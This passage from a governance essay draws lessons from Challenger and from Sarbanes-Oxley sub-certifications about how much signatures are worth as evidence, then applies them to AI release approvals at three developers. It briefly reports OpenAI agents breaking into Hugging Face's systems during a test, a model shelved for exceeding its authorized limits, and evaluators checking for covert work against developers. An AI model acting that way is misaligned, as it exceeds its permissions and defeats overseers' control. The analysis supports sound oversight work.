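Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas at about 5 a.m. that the matter was settled. When the Rogers Commission asked why he had not passed it on to Moore or Aldrich, he replied that he had seen "a document signed by Mr. Kilminster". He also believed Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous, and he was certain he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. Thomas testified that the launch would not have gone ahead if he had known about the 53-degree limit. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that Moore "would have hoped" someone would bring the objection to Level II. All of them were speaking after the disaster, when hindsight made it easy to be sure.

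Another objection did reach Aldrich that morning, but he didn't recognize it as one. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, feared that ice from the launch pad might damage the heat-resistant tiles. The president of its shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them said that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as concern about a small extra risk, not a request to stop. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and the decision to launch in those conditions questionable, although ice did not cause the accident.

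### Where the comparison with quarterly accounts holds

Challenger's certificates resemble a company's sub-certifications in their layers and timing. Each level relied on written assurances from the level below, and by launch day those assurances were 13 to 19 days old. The day before launch, NASA asked everyone whether anything had changed, as a careful company does before filing. The engineers in Utah said that something had, but their objection did not get past the middle of the chain.

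Companies have more ways to act on a doubt than NASA had. The chief financial officer can cut $700,000 from revenue or add a paragraph to the report, but Moore could only launch or wait. A company can also correct its accounts after publishing them. But NASA could have waited a day or two for warmer weather, while a company has a legal deadline for its report.

The evidence also differs, because accounts mostly describe the past and someone can usually count the stock. Nobody had ever launched a shuttle with its O-rings at 31°F, so no check available that night could have settled the argument. The outcome may then depend on which side has to prove its case. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". A plant accountant has no customer to accommodate, but his superior decides his bonus.

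Challenger is also a single case that people study because it ended in disaster. Mulloy pointed out that project managers dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore, and most of those decisions may have been sound. Each remedy has a drawback, because the people at the top could not read every doubt if all of them were sent up.

### Passing exceptions up word for word

The full text of an exception should go to the certifying officers as well as the disclosure committee. If Marshall had sent both Lund's recommendation and Kilminster's fax to Aldrich, Aldrich would have seen that Thiokol had reversed itself within a few hours. The form should also ask for a plain yes or no before the reasons, because Rockwell gave only reasons and NASA took them as a yes.

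At a company with hundreds of signers, someone has to choose which exceptions to pass on, so objections can again be filtered out before they reach the chief executive. The company can let signers mark exceptions that must reach the top, though some will overuse the mark. Others will write more blandly once they know that the chief executive, and perhaps one day an opposing lawyer, will read what they write.

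The record should contain the exception's original wording, the evidence, the decision, every later summary of the exception, the names of those who read it, and whether the signer agrees with the decision. Each condition needs a due date and a named person to check it. If the date passes without confirmation, the system should show the form as unsigned. Each waiver should state how many came before it and be approved by someone above the person who wants it. Under these rules, Mulloy's superiors would have had to approve the second waiver, and the sixth would have been hard to mistake for routine.

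### A route around the superior

Signers also need someone to turn to when their superior closes an exception they still consider valid. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the audit committees of listed companies to provide a confidential and anonymous channel for complaints about accounting. A signer with an unresolved exception could use that channel, or the company could name a contact in internal audit or the legal department who can reach the certifying officers the same day.

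A channel for objections is of little use if people are reluctant to use it. NASA had asked everyone to call Aldrich or Moore with objections about the weather, yet Rockwell never called. The experiment by Lowe and colleagues suggests that employees may be especially hesitant once a superior has signed. An independent person could help by calling a few signers before each filing and asking what they would have written if no superior were going to read it.

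Letting objections bypass a manager can leave that manager uninformed. Aldrich complained that headquarters and Marshall had discussed the O-rings directly with each other in the summer of 1985, leaving him out. A company can reduce this risk by telling the bypassed manager afterwards, unless the complaint is about that manager. Senior people will also receive some grievances that a division could have settled quickly.

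The log should record when the objection arrived, who received it, what answer the objecting signer got, and whether the certifying officers read it before or after they signed. An objection that arrives before they sign is of little use if they read it only afterward.

### A written plan for refusals

*One More Anniversary* doesn't spell out its suggested plan for refusals. A workable one could have four steps:

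1. The person who refuses writes down why, and what evidence would change his or her mind.
2. Someone outside the signer's line of command looks into the reason.
3. If the company still wants a signature, the replacement must know the subject, read the refusal and answer it in writing.
4. The refusal and the answer go up together to the certifying officers, who decide whether to proceed.

The same steps should apply when a signer refuses and then changes his mind, as Kilminster did. The certifying officers should check what he learned in between. A new test result or a letter from a customer is a good reason to change one's mind. If the file records only a meeting, the officers should speak to the signer themselves.

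The plan takes time when the company has the least to spare, and it gives each signer some power to delay a filing, which a manager could use to bargain over an unrelated budget. Asking for evidence limits this abuse, because a complaint about the budget isn't evidence that the revenue figure is wrong. The company should keep the refusal on file even if the signer later withdraws it, along with the name of everyone it asked to sign and when each person answered.

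### Protection for people who object

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits public companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of certain federal fraud laws or any SEC rule. A report to a supervisor counts, so an exception written on a sub-certification may be protected. An employee who wins a retaliation case can be reinstated with back pay.

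*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) concerned a research strategist who had to certify that his research reflected his own views. He reported to his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant it, and the bank later dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that employees must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Because the law protects the reporting of information, an employee who refuses to sign without giving a reason probably has a weaker claim, which is another argument for writing the reason down.

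The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives similar protection to some staff at developers of the most advanced AI models. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include many of the specialists who sign for a model's safety.

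California's AI law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that what they report reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. According to the National Law Review, they can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority over them at the company. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) puts it at danger to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. A tester who only thinks that a safety test was too short may not be protected.

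SB 53 also requires an internal channel for anonymous reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and quarterly summaries of the reports and its responses to officers and directors, excluding any who are implicated. Employees can sue over retaliation, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counts the channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights as progress.

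The channel works better for slow problems than for a release next week. If a specialist objects on March 3 to a release planned for March 10, the model could go out before the directors receive their summary at the end of the month. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small chain, because if only one person ran the test in question, everyone will know who complained.

Legal protection for people who object brings the company investigations and the risk of lawsuits, and makes it more cautious about dismissing a poor performer who has also objected. The protection also comes too late to change the decision. According to the Online Ethics Center, McDonald discovered at the launch that Reinartz had not passed on the engineers' concerns. After that, he could only tell the Commission about the teleconference.

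Companies should keep each report, the updates they sent, and the date directors received the report. SB 53 also requires them to notify employees of their rights in writing every year and have them acknowledge the notice. An acknowledgment shows only that people knew their rights, so an auditor should also ask what happened to the people who objected. Suppose five of 24 signers wrote exceptions last year, and four of those five have since left or lost responsibilities, compared with two of the 19 who signed without exceptions. There may be an innocent reason in each case, but the auditor should talk to all four.

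## What a stack of signatures is worth as evidence

In October, 22 of the invented manufacturer's 24 sub-certifiers signed without adding anything. After following up the two exceptions, an auditor still has to decide how much confidence the 22 clean signatures justify. Financial auditors already have rules on when they may rely on what a company's own people tell them. The rules don't quantify the value of a signature, but a short calculation helps to explain them and gives a rough idea of how much confidence a clean signature can add.

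### Why a signed statement does not replace a test

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, in the edition for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, includes AS 2805, a standard on management's statements to the auditor. In every audit, the chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign a letter confirming, for example, that they have given the auditor all financial records and disclosed any side agreements. These statements, called representations, count as evidence, but an auditor may not use them in place of audit procedures.

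The people who sign the letter are also responsible for the accounts, so if the accounts contain a mistake about stock, or a lie, the letter will too. The letter mostly repeats the claims the auditor is supposed to check.

A written statement still records what management told the auditor and makes misunderstanding less likely. Even after testing for undisclosed dealings with related parties and finding none, the auditor should get a statement that management knows of none. On a few matters there is little other evidence. For example, the auditor may find nothing else to confirm that a company intends to close a line of business.

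Under AS 2805, an auditor who finds evidence that contradicts a management representation should investigate and reconsider whether to trust management's other statements. If management prevents a necessary test on a material matter, for example by keeping the auditor out of a warehouse, a signed statement about that matter doesn't replace the test, and the auditor should qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

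Sub-certifications matter here because the officers who sign the letter may know about a matter "directly or through others in the organization". At Kraft Heinz, Hofmann's sub-certification helped the company prepare its assurances to the outside auditors. An auditor who accepts such a letter without testing its claims relies on a chain of people whose forms he may never have read.

Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standard on representations is ISA 580. ICAEW's *Written representations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the English and Welsh accountants' institute, explains that auditors need representations but that these are never sufficient evidence by themselves. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2008), the board began revising the standard in 2004 partly because auditors might be relying on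 representations too much. Some respondents wanted to keep an older rule requiring auditors to get representations on material matters when they could not reasonably expect to find other evidence. The board refused because it feared more over-reliance and thought such situations extremely rare.

### Why asking more people is not enough

A sub-certification questionnaire is a form of inquiry, the auditors' term for asking people questions. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, inquiry of company staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control works. Each answer depends on what the employee knows and is willing to tell, and the auditor can't see either. A customer's letter or a fresh count of the stock depends much less on the employee's candor.

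In a sub-certification, the company asks the questions instead of the auditor, so the answers deserve no more weight than answers given to the auditor directly. They may deserve less, because the auditor had no chance to ask follow-up questions.

AS 1105 also treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company and when the auditor obtains it directly. Sub-certifications do badly on both counts, since they come from inside the company and often pass on what someone lower down reported.

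Under the standard, "obtaining more of the same type of audit evidence" cannot make up for that evidence's poor quality, so if the signed forms are weak evidence, collecting more of them does not fix that.

### Whose work an auditor may use

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* lets auditors of a company's internal controls use tests done by internal auditors and other employees, to an extent that depends on each person's competence and objectivity. Competence means having the knowledge to do the task well, and objectivity means being able to do it impartially and honestly. An auditor should not use the work of someone who has very little of one, however much they have of the other. As the risk attached to a control rises, the auditor has to do more of the work personally. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026, leave these paragraphs of the standard unchanged.

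Expertise and honesty can't replace each other, because a signer objects to a wrong figure only if he notices the error and is then willing to report it. The chance that he objects is the product of those two chances. An expert who would notice 90% of errors but report only a tenth of the ones he noticed would object to 9% of all errors. An honest beginner who would notice only a tenth of errors but report every one he noticed would object to 10%. Someone middling at both, with a 55% chance of each, would object to about 30%.

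AS 2201 allows auditors to use other people's work, but a signature alone is not work. If a plant accountant's form is based on a count, the auditor may be able to use the count after looking at the count sheets and at who filled them in, but not if there are no sheets.

The SEC applied similar reasoning to companies in its June 2007 guidance on management's yearly assessment of controls. Companies may let employees assess the controls they themselves operate, but these self-assessments generally provide less evidence because the assessors are less objective. An accountant who skipped a check has a reason not to report it. The SEC expected direct tests or monitoring by more objective people where the risk is high, but management may decide that ongoing monitoring alone is enough where the risk is low.

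The same guidance limits what executives can claim to know from running the business. At a small company, managers who see the controls at work every day may need little other evidence. At a company with several layers of management, the SEC thought daily contact with the controls would generally not be enough, because the people at the top would not know enough about how they operate. These are also the companies that need long chains of sub-certifications.

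AS 1105 covers specialists separately. If an actuary employed by the company signs for its pension liability, the auditor should assess the actuary's qualifications and the company's ability to influence the result, then evaluate the data, assumptions and methods. The more the company can influence the actuary, the more persuasive the evidence has to be. The actuary's expertise makes the signature worth considering, but the auditor still has to test the company figures used in the calculation.

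Auditors have not always followed these rules. *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5*, a news item from IIA Nederland, the Dutch institute of internal auditors, quotes PCAOB findings on the standard, which has since been renumbered. In some cases auditors had done little or nothing to assess the competence of the people whose work they used, or had not adequately assessed their objectivity. This happened particularly with employees who were not internal auditors, a group that includes most sub-certifiers.

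### What one clean signature adds

Suppose the claim is that the manufacturer's stock figure is right. Before reading any forms, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance (p) that it is materially wrong. If it is wrong, each signer has a 30% chance (d) of objecting. Assume for now that nobody objects to a correct figure and that the signers judge independently.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such figures are wrong. One signer objects to 30 of the wrong ones and signs the other 70, along with all 900 correct ones. Of the 970 figures signed, 70 are wrong, so one clean signature lowers the chance of error from 10% to 7.2%.

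A second signer lets through 70% of what the first let through, and so on. The chance that a claim is wrong and that n signers all sign it anyway is p(1 − d)ⁿ. The chance that it is right, and that they all sign, is 1 − p. An auditor who sees n clean signatures knows that one of these two things has happened, so the probability that the claim is wrong is

p(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. With ten signers, only about three of the 100 wrong figures pass all ten, and the probability of error falls to 0.3%. If the inputs and assumptions were right, ten signatures would be very strong evidence.

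The number n counts only people who sign for the claim in question. The manufacturer has 24 signers, but only three vouch for the stock at the Ohio plant: the plant accountant, the division controller and the corporate controller. The other 21, including the head of tax, sign for something else. If the three judged independently, their signatures would leave a 3.7% chance of error. But the two controllers rely on the accountant. If that leaves each controller only a 5% chance of objecting, the chance of error after all three signatures is 6.6%, only slightly less than the 7.2% left by the accountant's signature alone.

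People sometimes object to correct figures. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of doing so. A clean signature then lowers the chance of error from 10% to 7.6%, rather than to the 7.2% it would be if no one objected to correct figures. An objection from that signer raises it to 40%. An auditor therefore learns much more from an exception than from a clean form, even if most exceptions turn out to be unfounded. The rules on representations follow the same pattern. A signed letter does not let an auditor skip any work, but under AS 2805 a refusal to sign one rules out an unqualified opinion and ordinarily leads the auditor to give no opinion or withdraw.

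### Ten signers and one printout

The 0.3% figure holds only if the ten people have separate chances to discover the error. One might count the stock on the shelves, another might compare purchases with sales, and a third might ask the warehouse owner for a list. In practice, all ten may read the same printout from the stock system. The printout is then a common source, meaning a single report, test or person that several signers rely on.

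If the printout has a 30% chance of revealing an error, and everyone who reads it reaches the same conclusion, then either all ten object or all ten sign. Ten signatures are then worth the same as one, and they lower the chance of an error from 10% to 7.2%. If the printout could never reveal this kind of error, the signatures leave the chance at 10%.

Most cases lie somewhere between ten separate checks and a single shared one. Suppose that when the figure is wrong, the printout has a 50% chance of hiding the error from every signer, and that otherwise each signer has a separate 30% chance of objecting. If c is the chance that the printout hides the error from everyone, then c + (1 − c)(1 − d)ⁿ replaces (1 − d)ⁿ in both places in the formula. In this example, ten clean signatures leave a 5.4% chance of error.

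Adding ninety more signers who rely on the same printout would lower the chance that the figure is wrong only from 5.4% to 5.3%. Further signers could not bring it lower, because in half of the cases in which the figure is wrong, none of them can see the error. But if an eleventh person counts the shelves without looking at the printout, and has the same 30% chance of objecting, that one signature lowers the chance from 5.4% to 3.8%.

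Even independent signers can add very little evidence. If each of the ten glances at the form and has only a 5% chance of objecting to a problem, their signatures still leave a 6.2% chance that there is one. A single signer with a 40% chance of objecting would provide about the same evidence. It would take 70 of these perfunctory signers to match ten who each have a 30% chance of objecting.

The table below shows the same cases for a familiar claim that starts with a 10% chance of error and a new kind of claim that starts at 30%.

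| Who has signed clean | Chance of error, starting at 10% | Chance of error, starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One signer, d = 30% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
| Ten independent signers, d = 30% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Ten signers who all object or all sign, d = 30% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
| Ten signers, d = 30%, with a 50% chance that a common source blinds them all | 5.4% | 18.1% |
| Ten independent but perfunctory signers, d = 5% | 6.2% | 20.4% |

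These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for sub-certifications. The comparison between the rows is more dependable than any single percentage. Whether signers are independent and how likely they are to object matter much more than how many there are. A company would get stronger evidence for its stock figure by having one more person check the shelves than by adding another layer of forms.

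The calculation also explains the rule against making up for poor evidence with more of the same. Evidence of the same type usually has the same weakness. Seventy managers who sign a form without reading the records will all miss an error that only the records show. The rule would be too strict if perfunctory signers were independent, because adding sixty to the first ten would then produce good evidence.

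A shared pressure can act like a common source. If ten managers lose their bonus when the stock figure falls, they may all have a reason to keep quiet about the same error, even if each of them counted separately. Collusion is the extreme case, and when circumstances suggest it, the PCAOB requires auditors to consider how it affects the reliability of their evidence. Signatures from ten colluding managers should be given the same weight as one signature from someone with a motive to lie.

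Before the Challenger launch, Lucas and others relied on Kilminster's fax, so Lucas's agreement added little to the evidence NASA already had from the fax.

### Estimating the chance that a signer would object

An auditor can't observe d directly but can estimate it from past errors. Auditors already review past accounting estimates for signs of management bias. They could similarly list the sub-certified figures that later proved wrong and count how many the signer had noted as exceptions. If twelve signed figures later needed correction and the signer had noted exceptions for two of them, the estimate of d is 17%.

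With only twelve cases, however, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 48% by the usual statistical standard. The list also leaves out errors that signers had corrected before anyone signed, which makes them look less alert than they are. Leaving out errors that nobody has discovered yet has the opposite effect, because the signers missed those too.

Direct tests avoid some of these problems. According to the SEC's 2007 guidance, they can also help show how reliable a company's ongoing monitoring is. Suppose internal auditors test a random sample of controls and find 20 that did not work, six of which the people who run them had reported on their forms. The estimate of d is then 30%, with a range of roughly 12% to 54%. The testers should not see the forms beforehand, because they may then look harder at the controls already flagged.

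The number of exceptions is also evidence. The manufacturer's 24 signers return 96 forms a year. If one form in ten covers something that is wrong and signers object to 30% of those, the company should receive about three justified exceptions a year. The chance of receiving none would be about 5% in one year and 0.3% over two. After two years without an exception, an auditor should therefore suspect that far fewer forms cover something wrong, that signers object much less often, or both. EY's survey suggests that auditors will often meet this situation.

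Testing some of the figures behind the clean forms can show whether the forms are clean because the company makes few errors or because its signers are not objecting to them. If a tenth of the figures tested are wrong, for example, the signers are not objecting.

When there are no usable records, the auditor can still judge each signer's competence and objectivity separately. To judge competence, the auditor can ask what the signer would need to look at to notice an error, and whether the signer looked at it. For objectivity, the auditor can ask who sets the signer's pay and what happened to the last person who objected. The answers won't produce a precise percentage, but they can show whether 5% or 30% is closer to the truth. The auditor should make a separate estimate for each kind of claim, because a manager who readily reports a missing invoice may stay silent about one of her own decisions.

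When one signature proves false, the auditor should reconsider others. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to assume that an error or fraud is an isolated occurrence. If a division controller signed off on a revenue figure she had good reason to doubt, her signature on the inventory figure is weaker evidence too. If she only copied what a plant accountant had told her, the auditor should look first at other forms that rely on the same accountant.

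### Errors that people fix before they sign

This calculation may miss the main benefit of signatures. A plant accountant who knows he will have to sign on Friday may recount the stock on Wednesday. The auditor then learns little new from his clean form, but the figure is more likely to be right. Similarly, the IAASB's staff wrote that asking for a representation in writing may prompt management to consider the matter more rigorously than an oral question would.

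The objection is correct, and the formula can account for it, because care taken before signing lowers p, the chance that the claim is wrong in the first place. Suppose the prospect of signing lowers that chance from 10% to 5%. Ten perfunctory signatures then leave a 3.1% chance of error instead of 6.2%. Even signers who would never write an exception could be worth having if they correct their own figures before signing.

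But an auditor can't infer this benefit from the signatures, and the experiments on signing don't justify lowering p in general. Evidence from the company itself is better. Dated corrections to the stock records in the week when the forms were due would support a lower p, and so would internal auditors finding fewer errors after the company introduced the forms.

The auditor should also avoid counting the same improvement twice. If p comes from recent tests of finished accounts, it already reflects whatever care the signers took and should not be reduced further for their diligence. If p comes from the years before the company had sub-certifications, some reduction may be justified.

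Signatures can also change behavior for the worse. A warehouse clerk who knows that ten managers will sign for the stock figure may leave it to them to find mistakes. If this raises the initial chance of error from 10% to 15% and the ten managers are perfunctory, their clean signatures leave a 9.6% chance that the figure is wrong, which is almost the same as the 10% chance with no signatures at all.

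## Who signs for the release of an AI model

An auditor needs to know who signs for an AI release and what that person vouches for before judging what the signature is worth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, publish frameworks that describe how they assess the most serious risks of their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and who approves the resulting decisions. The latest versions known at the start of December 2026 were published between April 2025 and July 2026.

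No public document shows any of the three companies using signed sub-certifications. Their frameworks describe drafts, recommendations and approvals, but no form on which a specialist personally vouches for one part of the evidence. The companies may use such forms anyway, since businesses seldom publish their internal paperwork. The public learned what Tolstedt had signed at Wells Fargo, for example, because the SEC sued her.

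### Anthropic's two approvers

The central document in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report passes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues comment on weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
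3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report together with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
4. The two share their decision, the report and the internal comments with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors.

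The third step most resembles the officers' certification under Section 302, because two senior people answer for work that others did. Since the comments are sent with the report, a doubt that a specialist writes down in the second step is more likely to reach the top than the O-ring warnings were at NASA. The policy does not specify whether the comments are passed on verbatim and with names attached.

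The board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after the two approvers have made it. But they must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its policy allows new models to come out between reports, so a Risk Report is not a release sign-off for a particular model. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose main risks the company has already analyzed in public, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer is also responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the risk assessments. The policy doesn't prescribe a form for that approval, so it could be a signed memo or a line in an email.

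Outside review comes late in this process. Anthropic sends the report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It requires this review only for its most capable models when the public version leaves out important information, or when the Trust requests one. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment. It also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can object to it but don't have to sign it.

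Anthropic adopted five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, according to its change log, so an approval given in March may have followed different rules from one given in June.

A review of the policy's first year, on Anthropic's public page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026), describes something close to an exception. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try a task several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic disclosed this in its internal report on the model's capabilities and considered the risk that it had badly underestimated the model to be low. The disclosure recorded a limit of the report's own evidence, as did the division controller's statement that she had not attended the count in Ohio.

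### OpenAI's advisory group

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

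The framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, whereas Section 302 does not allow officers to have anyone else sign for them. An auditor should therefore find out who made the decision and whether that person had read the group's recommendation or only heard about it.

OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the board's Safety and Security Committee would be independent of management, but it also provides for company leadership to brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee oversees launches with the full board and can delay a release. If the executives who want to launch also choose what to tell the committee, it faces the same difficulty as an audit committee that hears only a high-level oral account of the sub-certifications.

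OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the company's legal duties. It commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. This makes it much more useful than a general declaration of safety, because someone can later check whether the conditions have changed. The framework doesn't name a person who must sign the justification, and it mentions no certification by an officer or a subordinate.

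OpenAI has been revising these arrangements. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. No finished replacement for the framework is known.

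Since then OpenAI has extended its formal reviews to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of advanced training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI treats it as an aspiration and concedes that it is difficult to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. By the launch date, several people may already have approved a model for narrower purposes, and an auditor should not count those approvals as support for a release.

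### Google DeepMind's launch forum

The published account of Google DeepMind's process is the least detailed of the three. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) states that the Launch Review forum reviews Google DeepMind's model launches and approves releases.

Google DeepMind (2025) said that for the most serious risks, its staff write a safety case and an "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews it. The model becomes generally available only if that body approves. The phrase could refer to the Launch Review forum or another body.

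Google DeepMind's current rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter writer frontierrisk thought the update improved the framework overall, but called its new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

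Members of a forum can catch problems that each would miss alone. But an auditor cannot tell from the forum's approval who argued for the safety case, who doubted it, or whether half of the members relied on one person. The auditor would need the minutes and the papers that members received beforehand. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires approval from the holders of two named positions.

### The model OpenAI held back

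Internal tests can stop a release. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits. OpenAI itself said in November that it had held the model back.

The case resembles an exception that someone in authority acted on. It is better evidence than a promise in a framework, because the company gave up a planned launch. Still, the public doesn't know who first raised the problem, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the board committee took part, or how often the model went beyond its limits. The public also doesn't know whether anyone had approved the release and then withdrawn the approval.

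The timing also limits what an auditor can infer, because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the July attack. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, the company had also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety. The same test result might have mattered less in a quieter month. An auditor also can't tell from one stopped release how many other models passed with similar results, because the public sees the tests only for models that come out.

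### What the White House accord asks for

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the National Law Review describes it, the accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
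2. An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Public companies have similar layers for their accounts: management's controls, internal audit, the outside auditor and the audit committee. But the accord leaves out the certification, so no chief executive has to state that the controls worked or that a particular model was fit for release. The executives signed a promise about how their companies will behave, without vouching for anything that has already happened.

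The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It sets no qualifications for the outside auditor, specifies no test methods and does not require the results to be published. The National Law Review points out that the public may therefore have to take the companies' word that they passed.

In November, OpenAI presented its first arrangements with outside evaluators as support for its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the evaluators as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They study specific questions inside the company and don't approve releases. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. A specialist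 could sign for such narrow claims more easily than for the statement that a model is safe.

Apollo's terms, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The company would be attesting to an outsider, so this resembles the letter that officers give their financial auditors more than a sub-certification. It also raises the question of who inside OpenAI would confirm the facts first.

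Apollo can't freely find that out. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outsiders find what they have missed and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

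### What the state and European rules ask for

None of the rules that apply to releases is known to require a named officer to certify that a model is safe:

| Rule | Legal force | Must a named person certify a release? | Signed internal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | Not mentioned |
| California's SB 53 | Law | No | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 1, 2027 | No such duty known | None known |
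| Illinois's SB 315 | State framework similar to SB 53 | No such duty known | None known |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act | No | Not required, but companies must assign internal assurance |

California's SB 53 places its duties on the company. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance that makes sure people follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company can be penalized for a false report. But no executive has to sign the report, as officers must when they certify financial reports under Sarbanes-Oxley.

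The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's reasoning behind the law, which is to trust developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to verify developers' claims. A chain of sub-certifications could help with both, because each signed statement would give an inspector a claim to check and a person to ask. But a state would have to require such chains, or developers would have to adopt them voluntarily, as public companies did after 2002.

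New York and Illinois are among the states that SB 53 has inspired, according to the same Carnegie report, but similar laws can differ on who must sign. New York developers also have to register with the state, and a registration form is a likely place for an officer's signature. The officer would be vouching for the details in the form, so an auditor should not mistake the signature for approval of a model. The auditor should check the final text of both states' laws, and any implementing rules, for a certification clause.

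The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to describing a chain of responsibility. Its safety and security chapter requires participating companies to make specific people or bodies responsible for the oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of the most serious risks. Assurance means checking internally, and externally where appropriate, that the company's risk management is adequate. The company also gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including its reasons for going ahead. OpenAI has assigned oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. This division of tasks would make sub-certifications easy to introduce, but the code doesn't require the people responsible to sign statements for one another.

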